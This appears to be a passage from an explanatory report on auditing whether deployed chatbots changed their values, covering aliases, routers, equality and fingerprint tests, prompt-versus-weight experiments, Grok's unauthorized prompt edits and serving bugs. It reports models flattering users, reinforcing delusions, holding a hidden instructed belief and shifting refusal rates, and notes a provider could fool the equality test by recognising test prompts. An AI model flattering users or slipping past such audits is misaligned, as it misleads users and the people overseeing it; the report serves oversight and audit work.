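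Comparisons between whole generations of models leave even more possible causes open. *The Moving Target* (2026) examined 40 steps from one generation of open chat models to the next. Scores on trustworthiness tests moved by 8.0 points on average, against 2.2 in a simulation with no real change. The researchers describe this comparison as descriptive rather than a significance test, because the simulation doesn't account for the same questions being reused. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the values expressed by GPT models became more tightly clustered between GPT-2 and GPT-5, and attributed this to general training. But those models differ in size, data and post-training, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the change. The same study also compared models before and after instruction training, which is more informative about post-training. Testing a model during training,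 as Bhatia and colleagues did, can narrow the cause further.

Kirgis and colleagues found a much larger change behind a single alias, "gpt-5-chat-latest". In August 2025 the model behind it showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour (such as pushing back or suggesting outside help). By October the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results on the same 14 opening prompts barely changed, so the reversal probably wasn't caused by the simulated user or the grader. The researchers could not tell what OpenAI had changed.

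Vasilyev's daily record shows a shorter episode, on five days between September 15 and 21, 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 judged the presidents' actions much more neutrally. At its highest effort setting, it gave 14 per cent of them a score of zero, against 2.5 per cent on the other days before September 22. The episode ended on September 22, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev kept using Opus 5. Vasilyev had picked out the five days by looking at the data, so the significance test compared all the days before the release with all the days from the release onwards. The difference was significant on 11 of 12 measures.

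Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed, and the model gave the same knowledge cutoff every day. Vasilyev could not identify the cause. Testing whether the same model was answering throughout might have narrowed it down, but only if someone had run the test during those five days.

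## Finding out which model answered

When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in ChatGPT on October 7, 2026, the name covered three models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, most paying users got GPT-6 Sol, users on the Free and Go plans got GPT-6 Luna starting the next day, and the Pro reasoning option used GPT-6 Astra. Two people comparing GPT-6's answers that week could easily have been using different models.

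On October 29 OpenAI updated GPT-6 to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the update applied to the Free and Go plans and to people who had not signed in. On Plus and Pro it changed only the fallback, the model that takes over when a subscriber reaches the limit on GPT-6 messages. A Plus subscriber could therefore get the old style of answer before reaching the limit and the new style afterward. Both versions are called Luna, but the average answer on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, shrank from 3,361 to 2,970 characters.

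An investigator should therefore record the date, the plan, the product and roughly how many messages the user had already sent. Checking more than one list of updates also helps. On October 30, the ChatGPT release notes for the previous day mentioned only usage allowances.

### Names that move

Developers who use the API choose a model by name, but that name may be an alias. OpenAI introduced chatgpt-4o-latest in August 2024 and kept updating it to match the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. A program that requested it in January 2025 and again in April could get two different snapshots without any change to its code.

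OpenAI's API *Changelog* records similar moves in 2026. The company pointed gpt-5.2-chat-latest to a new snapshot on February 10 and did the same for gpt-5.3-chat-latest on March 16. On the same days, it announced changes to the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant, so anyone who noticed a shift while using either alias could trace it to an announced update.

The alias chat-latest is harder to follow. OpenAI introduced it on May 5 and pointed it to new snapshots three times by August 6. In June it pointed to the latest Instant model in ChatGPT, but the August entry described it as the latest model for Plus and Pro users. Those users got a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol that day, so the alias probably moved from a fast model to a reasoning model. A test that compared chat-latest in July and September would have compared two product lines. A name that looks like a version number can also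 be an alias. For example, a request for gpt-5.6 goes to gpt-5.6-sol.

Other companies distinguish fixed names from moving ones differently. In 2025 Anthropic's full API names ended in a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-20250514. Each referred to one fixed snapshot, while shorter aliases could switch to a different one. Later names such as claude-opus-4-6 have no date, so the name alone doesn't show whether it is fixed. Google had stable names such as gemini-2.5-flash, previews with a date, and names such as gemini-flash-latest that it moved to new releases after giving notice by email.

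A provider can also redirect a dated model name to a different model. In May 2025, Google redirected requests for the March 25 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the May 6 version. Anyone who kept requesting the March preview as a baseline was then comparing the new model with itself. Investigators should use fixed names where they exist, save the model identifier that the API returns with each answer, and check the provider's changelog for redirects.

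### Routers, limits and staged releases

In the ChatGPT app, the model can change in the middle of a conversation. In October 2025, OpenAI rerouted distressed conversations to GPT-5 Instant for users of GPT-5 Auto and of any non-reasoning model. A user who had picked an older model for its warmth could therefore get a reply from GPT-5 when she was upset. She might notice the change in tone and wrongly conclude that OpenAI had retrained the model she picked.

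The October release also included new training to help GPT-5 Instant recognise distress. For GPT-5 Auto users, the router's choice and one of the models behind it changed on the same day. OpenAI said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Asking is worthwhile, but a reply of "GPT-6" wouldn't show whether the model was Sol or Luna, or whether it was the version of Luna from before or after October 29.

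Usage limits can also cause a switch. Under the limits OpenAI published for GPT-5.5, Plus and Go users could send 160 messages every three hours before chats moved to a mini version. Free users' limits depended on their market, system conditions and individual usage, so two free users could be switched at different points. When OpenAI added GPT-5.4 mini in March 2026, paying users could get it as a fallback after reaching a limit but could not select it from the menu. According to OpenAI's *Luna Reserve in Codex and ChatGPT Work*, selected Plus and Pro accounts could continue with GPT-5.6 Luna after using up their regular allowance.

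A staged rollout gives a new version to some accounts before others. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions to different groups of users, usually at random, and compares the results. Either can make the model behave differently for two accounts on the same plan. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI wrote that a default setting in Work might give some Plus and Pro users GPT-6.1 Terra while others got GPT-6.1 Sol. It did not say whether this was an experiment.

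An investigator can look for such differences by asking the same questions from several accounts on the same plan at the same time. If the accounts fall into two groups that stay the same from day to day, the provider is probably assigning versions by account. If each account switches back and forth, a router or a usage limit is a more likely cause.

### More caution without a new model

Suppose an assistant uses two models for sensitive messages. The standard model declines 20 per cent of those it receives, and the cautious one declines 70 per cent. Neither model changes between March and April, but the router sends a random 10 per cent of sensitive messages to the cautious model in March and 30 per cent in April.

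March: 0.90 × 20 + 0.10 × 70 = 25 per cent declined

April: 0.70 × 20 + 0.30 × 70 = 35 per cent declined

The apparent shift is the change in routing multiplied by the difference between the models, or 0.20 × 50 = 10 points. With 500 independent sensitive prompts in each month, z is about 3.5, so an investigator would have good evidence that the assistant had become more cautious, even though neither model had. If sensitive messages make up 4 per cent of all traffic, the rate across all conversations rises by only 0.4 points, which a general sample would probably miss.

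A real router would send the messages it rates most sensitive to the cautious model, which makes the figures for each model misleading as well. Suppose 10 per cent of sensitive messages are severe, 20 per cent are borderline and 70 per cent are mild. The cautious model handles only the severe messages in March, then both the severe and borderline ones in April.

| Messages | Share | Standard model declines | Cautious model declines | March | April |
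|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10% | 80% | 95% | Cautious | Cautious |
| Borderline | 20% | 40% | 70% | Standard | Cautious |
| Mild | 70% | 10% | 30% | Standard | Standard |

The overall share of messages declined rises from 24.5 to 30.5 per cent. The standard model's rate falls from about 17 to 10 per cent because it no longer gets the borderline messages, and the cautious model's rate falls from 95 to about 78 per cent because it now gets milder ones. Someone who sorted the replies by model would conclude that both models had become more permissive, while users found the assistant more restrictive.

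Sending the same messages directly to each model solves this, if the API offers both. If the models' answers match those from March but the app's answers don't, the cause is the routing or something else in the app. Such a change may still be intended.

### Testing the answers themselves

If the provider doesn't reveal which model answered, an investigator can compare the answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only text. It asks whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source:

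1. **Choose the prompts.** Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the models to continue them.
2. **Collect answers.** They took about ten per prompt from a reference model and ten from the model under test, with the same settings. Each answer had at most 50 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. **Compare pairs.** For two answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same token.
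4. **Calculate the distance.** This is the average match among the reference answers, plus the average match among the new answers, minus twice the average match between the two sets.
5. **Compare it with chance.** The investigator shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the sources probably differ.

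Suppose that, on average, two reference answers match at 12 positions, two new answers also match at 12, and a reference answer and a new answer match at only 11. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 11 = 2. If both sets of answers came from the same source, the distance would be close to zero.

The test typically detected compressed weights, which are stored less precisely, and watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text, about three times in four (a median power of 77.4 per cent). It was much weaker against fp16, a mild form of compression. When Gao and colleagues compared entirely different models, the test detected every swap except some within the Llama family, where its power fell to about 75 per cent.

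In the result most useful for studying updates, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on code, then tested it on Wikipedia text. After a single training pass through 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. An investigator can therefore notice that a model has changed without guessing which topic the update affected, but the change may have nothing to do with values.

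The researchers then checked 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, spending less than a dollar on each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. At a 5 per cent threshold, one or two false alarms would be normal, so most of the eleven differences were probably real. Some services' answers were further from those of the released weights than a different model's answers would have been. Anyone can download Llama's weights to use as a reference, but for closed models such as GPT-6, the reference has to be answers saved earlier from the same API.

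The test can also focus on values if the investigator replaces token matches with a label for whether an answer takes a side. The distance is then the squared difference between the two shares of answers that take a side. For the earlier rise from 40 to 47 per cent, that is 0.07², or 0.0049. This version would miss any update that left the share unchanged, so it makes sense to run both versions.

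Partial swaps are much harder to detect. Because the distance is squared, a provider that sends a random 10 per cent of requests to another model produces 0.10², or 1 per cent, of the distance of a full swap. In the simple routing example, the move from 10 to 30 per cent produces 4 per cent of that distance. Counting refusals would work much better there, because the two models differ greatly in how often they refuse. A provider could also defeat the test by recognising the test prompts and sending only those to the advertised model.

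### Checking for substituted models

Substitution is a particular concern with shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) checked these services with LLMmap, a tool that treats a model's answers as a fingerprint and measures how far they are from the official model's answers. It also ran the equality test on three providers, using questions about mathematics, science and harmful requests.

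The two methods broadly agreed. At one provider, for example, the services sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official ones on both the mathematics and science questions. The researchers warned that passing the equality test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled answers. Fingerprinting can miss small updates. If the collection of known models includes only the March snapshot, a slightly retrained April snapshot may still match that one best.

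### Small changes in probability

Some APIs return the probability that a model assigns to each possible next token, usually as a logarithm. An investigator can ask for a one-word answer every day and record how likely the model was to say "Yes". If that probability falls from 62 to 55 per cent, a few requests can be enough to detect the drop, whereas someone who sees only the text needs about 770 answers from each date for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

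The figures vary slightly even when the weights stay the same, because servers don't always do the calculations in the same order. The investigator should measure this variation first, as with whole answers. A change to the serving stack can also shift the figures. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40 per cent faster in the API and said the weights were unchanged. A sensitive test might have flagged a change that day, and the changelog would have been the only public evidence that the weights were not the cause.

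Investigators can get some of the same sensitivity from an API that returns only text. They look for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first tokens, then ask for one token at a low temperature, the setting that makes a model favour its likeliest options. If d is the difference between the two tokens' raw scores and T is the temperature, the chance of the first token is:

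1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

When d is zero, the chance is 50 per cent at any temperature. Suppose a small update raises d to 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the chance rises only to 52.5 per cent, and detecting that reliably would take more than 6,000 answers from each version. At a temperature of 0.1, it rises to 73 per cent, and about 65 answers from each are enough. The prompts can be trivial because they only need to show that something changed. The investigator can then spend the larger budget on questions about values.

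| Method | What it needs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the chatbot | Access to the app | One name for several models or versions |
| Equality testing | Repeated answers, and saved answers or original weights as a reference | Partial swaps; special treatment of test prompts |
| Fingerprinting | Answers to set prompts, and a collection from known models | A version missing from the collection |
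| Tracking probabilities | An API that returns token probabilities | A provider that withholds them; changes to the serving stack |
| Near-tied prompts | Text answers and control over temperature | Fixed temperature; changes to the serving stack |

These methods can show that two sources differ, but not that a developer retrained its model or meant to change its values. They also work poorly on chat apps, where memory and routing vary between accounts.

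### When the old model is gone

Most of these comparisons require the old model or answers saved from it. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. A user who scrolls up in an old chat may be comparing two models without knowing it. OpenAI sometimes gives notice, as in May 2026, when it announced that it would remove o3 from ChatGPT in 90 days and GPT-4.5 in 30. Such notice gives anyone who expects to study a replacement time to save answers from the old model.

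Saved answers only cover the questions someone thought to ask. If users complain in October that a model has become harsher about divorce, saved answers about immigration from March won't help. Evaluators can still put new questions to a pinned version, which the provider keeps available under a fixed name. A pinned version can also serve as a control, as GPT-4o did when Kirgis and colleagues tracked the alias gpt-5-chat-latest.

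But the pinned version may not be the one that people used. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and withdrew chatgpt-4o-latest from the API the same month. The dated GPT-4o snapshots that remained were separate versions, so they only approximated the model that users missed. Even an exact match would lack ChatGPT's system prompt and memory.

Preserving old weights would solve part of this problem. Anyone can download and keep an open model, so its old versions remain testable. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Its staff could then ask an old Claude model new questions years later, but outsiders could do so only if Anthropic gave them access. To reproduce what users saw, the company would also need to keep the system prompts, router settings and serving code from the same dates.

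## Separating prompt and serving changes from changes to the model

A developer that still has the old weights and the old system prompt can measure how much each contributed to a change. It puts the same questions to every combination of old and new. Suppose an update replaced both on the same day, and the developer counts how often the assistant praises a bad plan:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
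|---|---|---|
| **Old weights** | 20% | 26% |
| **New weights** | 31% | 45% |

For users, the rate rose from 20 to 45 per cent, or 25 points. The new prompt alone adds 6 points (26 − 20), and the new weights alone add 11 (31 − 20). If the two effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 37 per cent, so the remaining 8 points come from the interaction between the new prompt and the new weights. Such an interaction could arise if, for example, the new prompt asks for a supportive tone and the new training made the model follow such requests more closely.

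The interaction belongs to neither change alone. Splitting it evenly gives each change 4 points, so the prompt accounts for 10 points and the weights for 15. Averaging each change's effect across both versions of the other gives the same result. The new prompt adds 6 points with the old weights and 14 with the new ones, an average of 10, while the new weights add 11 points under the old prompt and 19 under the new one, an average of 15. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) uses averages of this kind on a larger scale. It holds the model fixed and crosses two system instructions, one favouring truth and the other appeasement, with four other prompt features that can each be on or off, giving 32 combinations.

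The even split is only a convention, so a finding should include all four rates. The rates are also more useful than the split to someone deciding what to undo. Restoring the old prompt would lower the rate from 45 to 31 per cent, and restoring the old weights would lower it to 26 per cent. Those reductions, 14 and 19 points, add up to more than the whole rise because either step removes the interaction, which is therefore counted twice.

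An interaction is harder to measure than the separate effects because it depends on four noisy rates. With 500 independent questions in each cell, its standard error is about 4 points, so the 8-point interaction is barely significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Its size also depends on how the two effects are assumed to combine. If each change multiplied the odds of praise instead of adding points, the expected rate with both changes would be about 39 per cent, and the interaction would shrink to 6 points.

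The developer can also add the serving stack as a third factor, which makes eight combinations, or remove the prompt's lines one at a time. These tests don't show what anyone intended. But a prompt is written in plain words, so if one line causes the change, the investigator can read what its author asked for. The investigator would still need to establish whether the author had the authority to ask for it.

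### Testing through an API

Anyone can run the full experiment on open models. *ConSCompF* (2025), for example, crosses three small models with five prompt setups, ranging from no prompt to instructions for a brainstorming bot. With a closed model, an outsider needs API access to both snapshots and a copy of both prompts. API requests normally don't include the consumer prompt, so the investigator can run each snapshot with the old prompt and then the new one to fill in all four cells.

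If the prompts are secret, the investigator can still compare the chat app with the API:

| Chat app | API without the consumer prompt | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour shifts | No shift between the old and new snapshots | The prompt, router, memory or another part of the app |
| Behaviour shifts | A similar shift between snapshots | The weights |
| Behaviour shifts | A smaller shift between snapshots | The weights plus something in the app, or an interaction |
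| No shift | A shift between snapshots | The weights, with something in the app hiding the effect |
| Either | A shift on one fixed snapshot | The API's serving stack |

These are only starting points. The app may use a snapshot that the API doesn't offer. Testing through the API without a prompt also adds a third condition to the old and new prompts. In the invented example, the new weights add 11 or 19 points depending on the prompt, and they might add 3 with no prompt.

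A statistical test can show when something in the app changed. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts other researchers' test for copied system prompts. The investigator asks the same questions repeatedly in two periods, and another model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The test measures the gap between the two periods' average lists, then repeatedly shuffles the answers between periods to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large. Gao and colleagues' equality test also uses shuffling.

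In one experiment, Kröger and Barkett told three models to believe a political conspiracy theory but not mention it, then asked them general questions about politics. The test detected the added instruction in 185 of 186 comparisons and raised a false alarm in 2 of the 114 where the prompt had stayed the same. With the much longer prompt of xAI's Grok 4, it detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in 13 unchanged comparisons. But Kröger and Barkett assumed that the model itself stayed fixed, and retraining could set off the same alarm, so an investigator should also run the test on the API. The test may also be less reliable at detecting a mild edit than an instruction to believe a conspiracy theory.

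### Grok's prompt in February and May 2025

Two edits to Grok's system prompt in early 2025 changed the values it expressed. In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and looked at its reasoning. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Grok replied that it had instructions to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk owns xAI, Grok's developer, so the edit affected which criticism of him Grok would pass on.

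Chatbots can invent instructions, so Grok's reply was weak evidence on its own, but xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the edit. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. He said the employee had thought it would help, Musk was not involved, and xAI had reversed the edit once users pointed it out. By his account, the employee made the change deliberately, but the company had not intended it.

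In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball, animals and taxes. That pattern suggests an instruction in the system prompt, which applies to every topic. On May 15, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The edit changed both what Grok said about South Africa and how often it raised the subject. The person who made it may have wanted a particular answer about South Africa without wanting that answer in replies about baseball.

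That same month, Grok said it was sceptical of the figure of 6 million Jews killed in the Holocaust. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, xAI attributed this to the same edit. The link is less obvious, because an instruction about South Africa need not affect answers about the Holocaust. Anyone who has the altered prompt could test the link by asking Grok about the death toll many times, with and without the edit.

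After the May incident, xAI added measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, planned constant monitoring, and promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Users were the first to notice both edits. With published prompts, they can check the wording and test older versions through the API.

### Old prompts, new answers

The New York Times did this in 2025. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters ran Grok through its API with prompts that xAI had used on different dates, and asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July 6 prompt, which included an instruction to be "politically incorrect", it named the left. By July 11, xAI's edits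 had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy.

The reporters also tested a business version that runs without these instructions, and its answers were much more neutral. If they used the same model throughout, they measured the prompt's effect on one set of weights, which is one row of the crossed table. The difference in answers is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the slant. The instructions are also good evidence that xAI intended a shift of this kind, though not necessarily of this size. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so the prompts did not override everything the model had learned.

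The test can't explain all the changes that users of the public chatbot saw that month. On July 9, Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, so the chatbot's answers on July 6 and July 11 came from different prompts and different weights. To separate the two effects, the reporters would have needed to run both prompts on both models.

Timoneda's later *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared releases of Grok rather than prompts. It ran the same scripted conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. The simulated user first revealed a political identity, then asked for Grok's view and pressed twice for a direct answer. Another model scored the answers from 0 (ban abortion in all cases) to 10 (allow it in all cases).

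Grok 3 seldom took a position until the user pressed it a second time, but when it did, it agreed with users on both sides. Its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 took positions sooner and no longer moved towards liberal users. Its answers to them averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on the stage of the conversation. It still moved towards strongly conservative users, for whom its answers averaged 0.83. If refusals count as 5, the overall averages are 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, which barely show the change.

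Timoneda used xAI's API for Grok 4.3 and probably for Grok 3 too, so an edit to the public chatbot's prompt probably doesn't explain the new lean. New weights are a more likely cause, although the API's serving stack could also have changed. The lean fits Musk's public statements, but as Timoneda points out, an outsider can't tell whether xAI intended it or it was a side effect of other training decisions. No one can fill in the missing cells through the API, which no longer offers Grok 3.

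Developers can also use a prompt to correct a behaviour that came from somewhere else, so a successful fix in the prompt doesn't show that the prompt was the cause. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI edited Grok 4's prompt in July 2025 because the model tended to look up Musk's opinions when asked for its own. OpenAI later added a line to Codex's prompt to suppress mentions of goblins, which came from training.

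### Published prompts as evidence

Anthropic has published dated system prompts for Claude since July 2024. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, compared them with each other and with leaked prompts. Consecutive published prompts differed by an average of 1,319 words for Claude Sonnet and 1,424 for Claude Opus, counting both additions and deletions. The prompts averaged about 3,000 words in the five recent cases that the researchers examined most closely, so a typical revision is substantial.

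A revision's word count doesn't show whether it affected the model's values, because a single new sentence about political topics could change Claude's opinions more than hundreds of new words about a feature. The investigator should pick out the lines that concern values and test the old and new wording on the same snapshot. The Sonnet series also spans several models, so some revisions came with new weights. If Claude became more guarded on the day of such a release, the investigator could not tell from the published text alone whether the prompt was responsible.

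The published text is also incomplete. For five recent models, Patsakis and colleagues found that the leaked version averaged 20,215 words, compared with 3,080 for the published one. In four of the five, 76 to 94 per cent of the published text's five-word sequences also appeared in the leaked version, which suggests those leaks were largely genuine. Most of the extra material was about using tools.

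Safety rules made up 34.5 per cent of the published prompts and only 8.9 per cent of the leaked ones. But the leaked prompts are much longer, so they contain more safety text in total, about 1,800 words compared with 1,100. These figures are rough because the program that sorted the text was right in only 35 of 48 checked passages. Still, even if a published prompt hasn't changed, unpublished instructions that affect values may have.

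Leaked prompts are worse evidence of change over time than official ones. In one collection of leaked Claude prompts, about 15,000 words changed between versions, more than ten times as many as in the official series. Patsakis and colleagues treat this as a sign of inconsistent leaks rather than rapid editing by Anthropic. One leak may include the tool instructions while the next leaves them out. An investigator should find a complete earlier prompt without a line before claiming that the line is new.

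### A new prompt, then a new snapshot

In early 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant's prompt and then its weights. On January 22, it released a "Personality System Prompt Update" meant to make the model more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context. The title identifies the prompt as the cause and the accompanying note describes the aim, so this was an intended change. But the note does not quote the new instructions, so outsiders can't test their wording. OpenAI announced a change in style and gave no evidence that the model had become more flattering or changed its opinions.

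The February 10 update also reached the API. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "Not a huge change". Someone who compared ChatGPT in mid-January and mid-February would have seen the combined effect of both updates. A developer who used the alias gpt-5.2-chat-latest without the ChatGPT prompt would probably have seen only the second.

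That difference can be used to estimate the effects separately. Suppose the model's rate of agreeing with bad plans rose by 9 points in ChatGPT between those dates but by 2 points through the API. The new weights would then account for about 2 points, provided their effect did not depend on the prompt. The other 7 would come from the January edit, an interaction or some other change in the app. Answers saved from ChatGPT between January 22 and February 10 would help, because they would come from the new prompt running with the old weights.

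### Faults in the serving stack

The best public account of pure serving faults is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which concerns quality rather than values. It traces user complaints about Claude that began in August 2025 to three separate bugs, none of which changed the model's weights.

The first bug, introduced on August 5, sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long ones. It affected about 0.8 per cent of requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share. The share peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on August 31. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to get the same server for follow-up messages, so the bug could affect some users repeatedly and others not at all.

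The second bug, which began on August 25, sometimes gave very unlikely words a high probability. A few people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. The third bug could remove the best candidate from the list of most likely next words that Claude chose from, so the same question might get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. Anthropic confirmed this bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

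Anthropic reported worse answers and broken text, but did not report a shift in political stance, flattery or readiness to refuse. A bug could in principle cause such a shift. If a model's most likely answer to a yes-or-no question is "No" and a bug removes that word, the model may answer "Yes". An investigator who gave Claude a political questionnaire that week would have needed to repeat it after the repairs.

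These bugs also show that a fixed model name does not guarantee fixed behaviour. Someone who requested the same dated snapshot of Sonnet 4 in July and again on August 31 could have got noticeably worse answers the second time from identical weights. Comparing platforms would have helped reveal the cause. Amazon's cloud service also offered Sonnet 4, but the routing bug never affected more than 0.18 per cent of requests there, and the other two bugs did not affect the service. If a snapshot behaves differently through two providers on the same day, it makes sense to check the serving stack first.

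Anthropic missed the bugs at first partly because its evaluations were too noisy and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Its explanation also changed during the investigation. A notice that Willison (2025) recorded on September 9 listed Sonnet 4 among the models affected by the bug in Haiku 3.5. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 on September 12. By the September 17 postmortem, engineers had failed to reproduce that bug on Sonnet 4, although they removed the faulty code there as a precaution. An investigator who cites an early notice should check whether Anthropic has since revised it.

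The Claude Code episode of spring 2026 had both prompt and serving causes, and the reported harm was again to the quality of the model's work rather than to its expressed values.

OpenAI's accidental cut to thinking time in the Extended setting of GPT-5.2 Thinking was also a serving change. It happened on January 10, 2026, when the company shortened the Standard and Light settings after observing that users preferred faster answers. The company made another small cut to Standard on February 3 and restored Extended the next day. For 25 days, people who chose Extended for more thorough answers got less thinking than before. OpenAI reported no change in the model's values, so on the public evidence the cut affected only how long the model thought and perhaps the quality of its answers.

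But nobody appears to have published a test of GPT-5.2's expressed values at both thinking times, and Kaplan's experiment showed that switching reasoning off can change the values a model expresses. An investigator who found GPT-5.2 more agreeable in late January than in December would need to repeat the questions after February 4 with Extended selected. If the increase in agreeableness disappeared, the shorter thinking time would be a likely cause.

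The same thinking-time setting can also produce different amounts of thinking in different models. OpenAI tunes thinking time separately for each model and warns that the settings are not directly comparable. Comparing GPT-5.2 with its successor, both on Extended, may therefore change the thinking budget as well as the weights. Recording how long each model thought, or how many tokens it used, would at least reveal the difference, and testing both models at several settings would show whether it matters.

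## Reading specifications and release notes for evidence of intent

If the same question gets a different answer under the same prompt and settings, the weights have probably changed, and an investigator can ask whether the developer intended that change. The developer's internal plans would be the best evidence, but outsiders rarely see them, so they usually have to rely on behaviour specifications and release notes.

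OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024, so investigators can't use it to judge earlier changes, such as GPT-4 becoming less likely to answer opinion polls in June 2023. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company said it would publish new versions on GitHub, which records each edit, but would not write a blog post about every version. An investigator should therefore compare the versions, starting with the last one before the change in behaviour.

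### What a public specification can show

In its March 2026 account, OpenAI described the Spec as a target, not a claim that its models already meet it. It usually describes the behaviour OpenAI intends for zero to three months ahead. It covers the model but not the whole product, so it excludes features such as memory. It also leaves out training recipes and some internal policies, so a behaviour the Spec doesn't mention may still be one OpenAI wanted.

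OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Spec. Each should leave a different pattern when an investigator tests old and new snapshots:

| OpenAI's reason | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| Training lags behind the text | The text changes, but the model behaves as before |
| Training accidentally teaches something that contradicts the text | The old snapshot follows the text and the new one doesn't |
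| Training can't cover every situation | Both snapshots fail on rare or unusual prompts |
| The model learns the right answers for unintended reasons | The new snapshot does well on familiar prompts and badly on new kinds |

A lag between the text and the model can't explain why the model starts to behave differently, because in a lag only the text has changed. Gaps in coverage can't explain it either if both snapshots fail on the same prompts. If a model starts to break an old rule, that suggests training taught it to do so by accident or the model learned a lesson for the wrong reasons.

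OpenAI says it treats teaching a model something by accident as a serious bug, and that it fixes the mismatch between the model's behaviour and the Spec by changing one or the other. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour was intended, unless the investigator knows which came first.

### Timing

In October 2025, OpenAI deliberately changed a model's behaviour before updating the Spec to describe the change. On October 3, it released a version of GPT-5 Instant trained to recognise signs of distress, and announced the training and its purpose in that day's release note. The Spec's expanded guidance on distress followed on October 27. Someone who read only the Spec might conclude that OpenAI had noticed an accidental change and written a rule to match. OpenAI describes much of its work on the Spec as translating existing policy into simpler language, so the public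 text may well come last. The relevant date is therefore that of the earliest evidence of the aim, in whichever document it appears.

The same revision may help explain a shift that Kirgis and colleagues could not. By October, the model behind a GPT-5 alias had stopped reinforcing delusions and mostly pushed back. Under the new text, models should acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing ungrounded ideas, which is close to what the researchers measured. This makes it more likely that OpenAI intended the change. The October 3 note is weaker evidence because it mentions distress but not delusions.

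### Wording

The Spec already included an instruction against flattery ten weeks before the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for being too flattering. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* (2025) quotes the February 2025 version's instruction not to be "a sponge that doles out praise". Because this instruction was explicit and predated the update, it is good evidence that flattery was not OpenAI's official aim. It doesn't show whether anyone at the company foresaw the flattery or accepted it as a downside.

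The same version also described a warm and empathetic default style. This is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted some of what users got, because a general request for warmth fits almost any friendly change, including one that nobody planned. A passage is useful evidence of intent only if it would have been less likely to appear if the developer hadn't wanted this particular behaviour.

Some passages are specific but cover only part of a change. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, the February 2025 text stated that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". If a model became more willing to discuss abortion that spring, this line would be evidence that OpenAI intended the change, but not that it intended any accompanying shift to the left or right in the model's answers.

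The October 2026 version includes an example precise enough to use as a test. A user says in one conversation that he is a committed Democrat and later asks about a Supreme Court decision. GPT should give him both sides unless he explicitly asks for a partisan view. An investigator can run this exact case, then ask the same question as a declared Republican and compare the answers. OpenAI had already stated this principle in March 2026, writing that only an explicit instruction should override objectivity and that such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

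People can disagree about whether an answer breaks even a precise rule. When OpenAI built tests from the Spec, its grading model was more accurate with a short note on what each prompt was testing than with the Spec alone. An investigator who claims that an answer breaks a rule should have at least one other person judge it without knowing which snapshot produced it.

### Edits made afterwards

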